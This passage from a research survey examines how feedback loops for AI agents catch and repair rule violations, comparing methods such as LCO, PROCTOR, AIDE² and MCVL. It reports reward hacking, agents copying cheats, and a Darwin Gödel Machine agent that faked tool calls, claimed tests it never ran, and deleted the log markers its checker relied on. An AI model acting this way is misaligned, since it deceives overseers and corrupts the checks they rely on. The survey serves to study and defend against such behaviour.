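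In a second study, the reviser could not edit the answer format. Qwen3-4B then broke only 5% to 7% of correct answers, and rewriting the original playbook barely changed its score on new questions. The model was 20 percentage points more likely to repair a failed question when shown that question than when shown a different failure from the same category. For a second model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points, which could be chance. Rejecting rewrites that lowered the score on a separate set of questions reduced the share of correct answers that Phi-4-mini broke from 14.0% to 9.6%. These results suggest locking whatever the reviser has no reason to change, and rechecking every constraint after a repair, including those the feedback message didn't mention.

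Feedback helped most when many failures had the same cause. He's first study also used a playbook with faulty rules planted in it, including one to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Rewrites based on a specific failure raised that playbook's score by 5.4 points on average.

But the model sometimes misunderstood what had gone wrong. Another planted rule required counts to be written in words, so the model answered "five" where the scorer expected "5". None of the 12 rewrites based on such failures overcame the rule, and two stated it more firmly. In six cases the model concluded that it had failed to follow the rule, when following it was the mistake. The feedback included the correct answer but didn't identify which rule had caused the error.

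Detail can also get lost between the detector and the reviser. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites coding agents, one model reads the record of a failed task and proposes a general improvement. A coding agent then carries out the proposal without seeing the failure. Of 145 rewrites in the public logs, 12 fixed the failure that had prompted them. About 16 would have fixed it if the choice of failure had made no difference.

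### Writing the constraints first

Wan and colleagues' method, LCO, prompts the model to write three to five specific safety constraints for its task, such as not deleting protected files, and adds them to the instructions before the work begins. The model then writes several candidate tweets or actions. The system combines the best candidates, alters the worst, and has GPT-4o choose from the whole set. If every candidate breaks the constraints, the system stops.

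They compared LCO with two simpler remedies on the tweet and tool tasks. One was a prompt that told the model to put safety before helpfulness. The other was a self-check, which is closer to violation feedback. After each tweet or action, the model judged whether its own output was safe, and if it wasn't, the model received that verdict and tried again. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Method | Runs with rising toxicity | Runs with unsafe actions | Helpfulness score |
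|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 76% | 22% | 7.6 |
| Safety-first prompt | 70% | 16% | 7.6 |
| Self-check and retry | 74% | 7% | 4.2 |
| LCO | 37% | 7% | 7.3 |

The self-check reduced unsafe actions as much as LCO did, but it made the agent much less helpful and hardly affected toxicity. The detector may explain why the self-check worked better on unsafe actions than on toxicity. It only classified tweets as harmful or not, and a tweet can get slightly more toxic every round without being classified as harmful, while an attempt to delete a protected file is easier to recognise.

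In LCO's toxicity experiment, Google's Perspective API both rated the candidates during the search and graded the tweets. GPT-4o made the final choice, but from a set shaped by Perspective's ratings, so some of the improvement may come from tweets that are toxic in ways Perspective misses.

A version of LCO that wrote the constraints but skipped the search avoids this problem. Toxicity rose in 42% of its GPT-4 runs, so most of the drop from 76% doesn't depend on selecting tweets with Perspective. With the search alone, toxicity rose in 61% of runs, so writing down the constraints seems to account for most of the improvement.

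The size of the drop in unsafe actions is less certain. GPT-4's rate under LCO is 6.99% in the main results but 0.69% in the test of LCO's separate parts, for what appears to be the same measurement. These percentages fit ten unsafe runs and one unsafe run out of about 144. Either rate would be a large improvement on 22%.

The safety-first prompt also did better than LCO on toxicity for two of the four models. With GPT-3.5, toxicity rose in 42% of runs with the prompt and 46% with LCO. With Qwen2.5-72B, it rose in 35% with the prompt and 43% with LCO. These gaps are small enough to be chance, but the prompt uses far less compute. With five candidates per step, LCO made about 34 model calls per task, compared with fewer than five for an agent with no remedy.

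A model can list only the constraints it thinks of, and a model that overlooks a danger while working may also overlook it beforehand. Still, a detector can check the model's work against a written list, and any later message can cite a specific constraint from it.

### Asking a model not to cheat

A general instruction costs almost nothing, but its effects vary widely. In 2025 METR tried several additions to the prompt for one task. Rogero reproduces the results:

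| Addition to the prompt | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Rogero doesn't give the number of attempts, but every rate is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 attempts per prompt. If that is right, the wording with the fewest hacks prevented two, and even the rise to 95% could be chance. We can't tell from this comparison which wording works best, but none came close to solving the problem.

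Wording matters more in other settings. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* (2025) found that behaviour in four scenarios was highly sensitive to the prompt. In Ghosh's experiments, the instruction that nearly ended Claude Sonnet 5.5's cheating named the exact act it prohibited, unlike a general instruction such as "do not cheat".

Naming the act isn't always enough, however. In one BAITBENCH task, the data contain several measurements from each source, such as a user or a device. An agent can score well on the public test by looking up a source's average result in the training data, but this is useless on the hidden test, which contains only new sources. In half of the runs, Prasad and colleagues gave agents a rule that named this kind of overlap, along with duplicates and leaks. Under the rule, a gain from any of these didn't count as a success, and agents were not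 to choose a final solution that relied on one.

The rule reduced reward hacking from 60.2% of runs to 54.0%, averaged over seven agents. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change, falling from 62% to 38%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51% to 59%, which could be chance. Without the rule, an agent might reasonably have thought it was fair to use a source's average, so the 60.2% may include some honest misunderstandings. Misunderstanding is a much weaker explanation for the 54.0%, because the rule prohibited the shortcut.

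Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to label each experiment valid, invalid or unsure, give a reason, and not keep any they marked invalid. Among runs that logged at least one experiment, agents hacked in 56.3% with this step and 55.6% without it. The step relied on agents to find their own violations, as retrospection did in the 100-step programming loop.

The rule did change what agents wrote about their work. Prasad and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs in which agents hacked both with and without the rule. Agents openly questioned the shortcut's validity in 9.7% of these runs without the rule and 26.5% with it, but submitted it anyway. Nothing in the loop acted on these doubts. A detector that read the agents' notes could have caught some of these hacks and returned the work for repair. BAITBENCH didn't test that, because no agent was told that a particular submission had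 broken the rule.

### Marking a cheat as rejected

Many loops give feedback by labelling earlier attempts. Vaid tested such labels in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem had one visible test with a wrong expected value, so correct code always failed it. Every agent's instructions forbade special cases for test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. In most experiments, the agent then saw a record of its teammates' submissions.

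A rejection label often failed to stop agents from copying a cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw those cheats with the reviewer's labels, and 59 of the 172 cheated. In another experiment, agents saw a cheat labelled as accepted, and 96% copied it. This fell only to 68% when agents were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

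One reason may be that the agent can't tell from a label such as "rejected" what was wrong. It still sees working code that passes a test nothing else will pass. In most of the experiments, agents also knew that any submission that passed the visible tests counted as accepted, so an agent that tried the cheat and saw it pass had some reason to doubt the label.

A message that named the problem worked much better. When an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat that identified the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In a separate experiment, one warning reduced the number from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2.

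The warning was much less effective when it conflicted with the score. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The same conflict could arise in a revision loop that reports a violation alongside a high visible reward, because the reviser would also learn that breaking the rule worked. Withholding the reward until the reviser has repaired the violation would avoid the conflict, though Vaid didn't test this.

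Agents also repeated cheats they believed were their own. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated again, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

The effect carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. Starting a new conversation after a violation may therefore remove much of its influence.

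Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and others behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Agents also received the warnings before they submitted anything, so the warnings resemble a well-timed instruction more than feedback on an agent's own violation. The tests were impossible to pass without cheating, whereas a reviser in an ordinary loop can often repair its work and still score well.

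Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading. A loop could delete them and still name the broken constraint in the next prompt, so the reviser would know what to avoid without seeing code that shows how to break it.

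## Keeping the violation signal out of the reviser's reach

A message that names a broken constraint helps the reviser repair its work, but it also reveals something about the detector, just as the message about N = 7 reveals one of the tests. If the loop keeps reporting violations until none remain, the reviser also works to avoid reports, and the detector's output becomes part of the visible reward. A program can then do well on both the tests and the detector and still be wrong on every input that neither covers.

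Giving the reviser less feedback can also do harm. In He's experiments, rewriting a playbook with no feedback did nearly twice as much damage as rewriting it after seeing a specific failure. The dilemma also arises when the signal changes a model's weights, because training against a monitor can teach a model to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it. The severity of the problem depends largely on what the reviser can edit and read.

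### An agent that deleted the evidence

A reviser that can edit the code behind a violation signal can change the signal instead of learning from it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Darwin Gödel Machine* when they used their system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside its coding agents. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and a result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it reported six passing tests that it had never run.

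The agent's code wrote markers into its log whenever a tool ran. The model's fake tool calls imitated the log, including the markers, so a checking function searched the model's own text for them. Agents could earn up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks, for avoiding fake calls and using real tools.

One agent reached a score of 1.67 honestly over 150 rounds. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rewrites because it had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers. The model kept faking tool calls, but the function could no longer detect the fakes without the markers.

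A comment in the edited code describes the change as a move to a "structured format", so the original aim may have been to tidy the code. The loop would have rewarded the change whatever its aim. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents when it chooses which one to rewrite next, so the false score made later agents more likely to descend from this one.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking function from the agents. They report more frequent hacking when the agents could see it, but give no rates. Hiding it wasn't enough, because the function relied on evidence from code the agents could edit. A log kept outside the agents, like the one Ghosh used, would have removed that weakness. A simpler precaution would have been to fail any run whose log contained no markers.

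### Separate roles in PROCTOR

A loop can also lose its signal even when the detector is unchanged. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an early prototype in which one model, the optimiser, rewrote the instructions of another, the judge, which rated qualities of code from 1 to 5. The loop kept whichever instructions brought the ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose with no ratings, and the program that read its answers silently filled in a 3 for every quality.

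The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the rewrite. Only a human audit caught the mistake. A small example shows how this can happen. If the reference ratings for four programs are 2, 3, 3 and 4, a judge that overrates them at 4, 4, 4 and 5 is off by 1.25 on average, while a judge that gives every program a 3 is off by 0.5.

The paper's remedy is PROCTOR, a prompt-revising system in which no component both proposes a change and applies it.

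| Role | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | explains why training cases failed | propose new wording |
| Optimizer | drafts a change to the prompt | run tests or apply its own draft |
| Teacher | judges the draft's wording | edit the draft or run tests |
| Orchestrator | runs tests, applies changes and keeps the records | apply a draft that fails a check |

The first three roles are language models without tools, so they can't search the computer for answers. Before the Teacher reads a draft, the Orchestrator runs mechanical checks and rejects any draft that adds more than one worked example, makes more than two edits (five for an approved restructuring), tells the agent to read files or run commands, or changes the required output format.

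Let $S$ be the current prompt, $p$ the draft, and $S \oplus p$ the prompt with the draft applied. $M(p)$ is 1 if the draft passes every mechanical check and 0 otherwise, and $T(p)$ is the Teacher's verdict in the same form. The Orchestrator applies the draft only if

$$M(p) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad T(p) = 1,$$

and keeps it only if

$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S),$$

where $R$ is the pass rate on the training cases. The Teacher can veto a draft, but it can't rescue one that failed a mechanical check.

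PROCTOR also sets some cases aside at the start and never shows them to the other roles. The Orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate on these held-out cases, and raises a warning if the training rate goes up while the held-out rate doesn't. The acceptance rule doesn't use the held-out rate, so an overfitted draft can stay in the prompt until somebody responds to the warning. But this also means the held-out cases don't automatically steer the search, so they stay informative for longer.

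Another safeguard came from a mistake in a test suite. One of the suite's 47 contract cases wrongly expected agents to flag the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Agents with access to old result files passed all 47 cases, and one had written in its reasoning that it would copy the expected text exactly. With the files and tools removed, the score was 68.1%. PROCTOR therefore plants a case in each suite that no honest agent could pass, and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. Such a case can expose leaked answers however the agent got them, unless the agent deliberately fails it. It wouldn't expose an agent that learned to get high scores from the judge by using the right keywords.

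The paper reports 13 rejections or reversals over about 50 rounds on ten suites. Six were drafts that passed both the mechanical checks and the Teacher but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The count also includes the deleted rubric, but the paper says elsewhere that the loop had adopted it, so the safeguards may account for only 12.

This is a field report from one company's systems, not an experiment, and it includes no run of the same loop without the safeguards. Most of the suites have fewer than 20 cases, too few for PROCTOR to hold any out. The best evidence of real improvement comes from a suite of 100 cases, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones. According to the paper, such a close match is unlikely to be coincidence. But the held-out gain amounts to two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged suite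 could change the result by one case.

PROCTOR faces a version of the feedback dilemma and handles it differently for different detectors. When a draft breaks a mechanical limit, the Orchestrator tells the Optimizer exactly why. Revealing a limit of one example does no harm, because any draft that meets the limit also achieves its purpose, and hiding it only wastes attempts. Two rejections seem to have happened because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed one. The check for commands is less safe to reveal, because it searches for known phrases and an optimiser that had the list could word its commands differently.

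The Teacher's objections carry the most risk because they are one model's opinion of whether the wording will work on new cases. The Optimizer gets three attempts and retains the objections to its earlier drafts. The paper concedes that a draft that passes on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better at satisfying the Teacher.

### Private scores in AIDE²

AIDE² sends its research agents no violation messages. The agents see public scores while they work, and the loop keeps a rewrite of their code only if their finished solutions do better on private data. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether this selection had made the agents less prone to reward hacking on GPU kernels, a kind of task not used in the selection.

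The test had 38 pairs, each a kernel and one of three kinds of model whose training would use it. A result counted as a hack if the kernel ran more than 2% faster by itself but then crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up there.

| Agent | Hacking rate | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 55% | 21 of 38 |
| Agent adopted at step 47 | 39% | 15 of 38 |
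| Agent adopted at step 85 | 32% | 12 of 38 |
| Agent that people had developed | 39% | 15 of 38 |

The fall from 21 to 12 is suggestive. If the pairs were independent, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. But they aren't fully independent, since they share three kinds of model, and the agents all come from a single run of the loop. The drop from 15 to 12 could easily be chance.

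The cause is also unclear. Private scoring may have favoured agents whose methods hold up on unseen data. But the final agent's prompts also include a reminder that a private test will score the solution and an instruction to prefer robust approaches. This wording alone might explain some of the drop, and nobody has tested the agent without it. The rate would also fall if the later agents sped up fewer kernels, because a kernel that isn't faster by itself can't count as a hack. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that the final agent's robustness features, which include the prompt wording, may account for the drop, but their results don't identify which rewrites caused it.

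The rejected rewrites give more direct evidence that private scores changed what the loop kept. About a quarter of those that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public scores, so a loop that selected on public scores could have adopted them. Some of these reversals are probably noise, since many of the private grades differed by less than the usual variation between runs.

However, the reviser that rewrites the agents can read the private scores, and one of its rewrites changed how the scoring worked. A scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the rewrite added a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation when it could have exploited it. But the repair would also tend to raise the agent's grade, so the incentive was the same as for a hack. The same access would let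 a reviser patch a scoring script for a bad reason, so it would have been safer for the reviser to report the bug and let someone else fix it.

### Judging a lesson by earlier values

Private data can be used to judge a revision after the reviser has made it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents MCVL, a method intended to judge an experience before the agent learns from it. MCVL works with reinforcement learning agents that store experiences and train on them repeatedly. Each experience records a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation.

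When a new experience arrives, MCVL makes two temporary copies of the agent. One trains for a while on the stored experiences alone, and the other trains for equally long with the new one included. MCVL then scores the behaviour of both copies with the agent's present estimate of value,

$$\hat{G}_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R_\psi(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n).$$

Here $R_\psi$ is the agent's learned prediction of the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $Q_\theta$ is its estimate of the reward that follows after $n$ steps, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. $Q_\theta$ stays frozen during the comparison. MCVL stores the new experience only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the copy that did not.

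In one test, the agent's job is to move a box upwards, and a new cell at the bottom pays a bonus of 5 for behaviour that pushes the box down. A copy that trains on the bonus starts heading for the cell. The old estimate scores behaviour on moving the box up and doesn't include the bonus, so this copy scores lower and MCVL discards the experience. When Opryshko and colleagues moved the bonus to a place where collecting it didn't interfere with the box, MCVL accepted every experience and the agent learned to collect it, so the method doesn't reject experiences just because they are unfamiliar.

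They also prove a limit on the damage. Let $J$ be the true value of a copy's behaviour and $\hat{J}$ its estimated value, with $+$ for the copy that trained on the new experience and $0$ for the other. If the estimate is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, then accepting the experience implies

$$J_+ \ \ge\ \hat{J}_+ - \epsilon \ \ge\ \hat{J}_0 - \epsilon \ \ge\ J_0 - 2\epsilon.$$

Accepting one experience can make the result at most $2\epsilon$ worse than leaving it out. This bound covers a single decision, but an agent makes thousands, so small losses could add up. Learning also continues to update the estimate between comparisons, and the estimate can drift along with the agent.

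In seven small simulated environments, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned to hack. Much of the protection came from starting with clean data. In the box task, MCVL without any clean early training hacked like an ordinary agent. A simpler version, which permanently froze the reward prediction and accepted every experience, did as well as MCVL in five of the seven environments but failed badly where the frozen prediction contained errors.

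MCVL can't block a hack that the agent already values. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the CoastRunners boat, which would have learned early on to value the targets. In another environment, a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered, and the agent using MCVL avoided it only when the researchers supplied a simulation that tracked which plants were actually watered. As with the deleted markers, the check depended on evidence the agent couldn't distort.

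Discarding bad experiences also worked better than storing them with a large negative reward, the reverse of the result in the coding benchmark with the replaceable test function. The reason is specific to MCVL, which recognises a hack by letting a copy learn it. Stored punishments stop the copy from learning the hack, so the next one looks harmless.

### What accept-or-reject decisions give away

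Even if the reviser can't edit the detector and sees only whether the loop accepted each proposal, never a score or a reason, those decisions still give it information. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with machine-learning competitions, where a leaderboard scores entrants' predictions against hidden answers.

An entrant who knows nothing can submit hundreds of random lists of yes-or-no predictions, keep those that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The vote adds up the small advantage each surviving list has over chance. With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden answers, the final score beats 50% by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions against 4,000 hidden answers would produce a score of about 57%, but the same method would get 50% on fresh questions.

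Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, applies the argument to revision loops. If the reviser receives $k$ yes-or-no answers, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories, and its choices can lead to at most $2^{k+1}$ different programs. Let scores run from 0 to 1. For any one program chosen in advance, the chance that $N$ random test cases overstate its true score by more than $r$ is at most $e^{-2Nr^2}$. Multiplying this by the number of programs and setting the result equal to an acceptable risk $\beta$ gives

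$$r = \sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

If we accept a 5% chance of being wrong, ten rounds need about 530 test cases to guarantee that the score is no more than 0.1 too high, and a hundred rounds need about 3,650. Gallego's own loops, which tuned GPU programs, used about three cases, too few for the formula to guarantee anything. The loops also returned detailed measurements, which reveal far more than a yes or no. Of 53 programs that became faster on the tested settings, 16 failed to do so on a hidden one, though two of those had reached the limits of the hardware.

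These calculations describe the worst case, and ordinary search seems to fall far short of it. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based research agents develop models, telling them only whether each model improved on the best so far. On five classification tasks, scores on the data used for this feedback differed from scores on untouched data by at most 1.9 percentage points. The agents also did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

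Improvements are rare, which limits what the answers reveal. If seven of 50 submissions are improvements, there are about 14 million ways to arrange the yeses and noes (the first submission always counts as an improvement), which is equivalent to about 24 yes-or-no answers, not 50. Blum and Hardt's remedy also relies on improvements being rare. Their leaderboard publishes a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, so small differences due to luck reveal nothing.

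Direct access did much more damage. When Bertran and colleagues let agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the score was inflated by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

A careless task description can reveal a hidden test just as access to the test file can. In three of Gallego's tasks, the instructions mentioned the hidden setting by mistake, and some models wrote special code for it that passed the hidden test. When Gallego removed the mentions and reran the tasks, that special code disappeared, and one program's result on the hidden setting fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times. Some hidden settings were also easy to guess because they came from a short list of industry standards. In the speed task, N = 10,000 would also be easy to guess, so N = 7,391 would be a better hidden test.

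*VERSE* (2026), a method for revising the code around an agent, treats the amount of feedback as a tradeoff. Results from hidden tasks can help the reviser by showing which edits generalize. But the more distinct messages the reviser could receive, the more the hidden score may overstate how good the final version is. Restricting the messages to a few possible values reduces this risk.

More test cases reduce this kind of error, but they don't help with a detector's blind spot. Another thousand positive values of N won't expose a program that fails on negative ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* similarly distinguishes new cases from new judges. New cases can show that a prompt has memorised the old ones, but if the same biased judge scores them, they won't expose a trick that fools that judge on every case. The paper also recommends keeping a final set of cases untouched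 until the search is over, because even an overall pass rate leaks information once people use it to decide which version to keep or when to stop.
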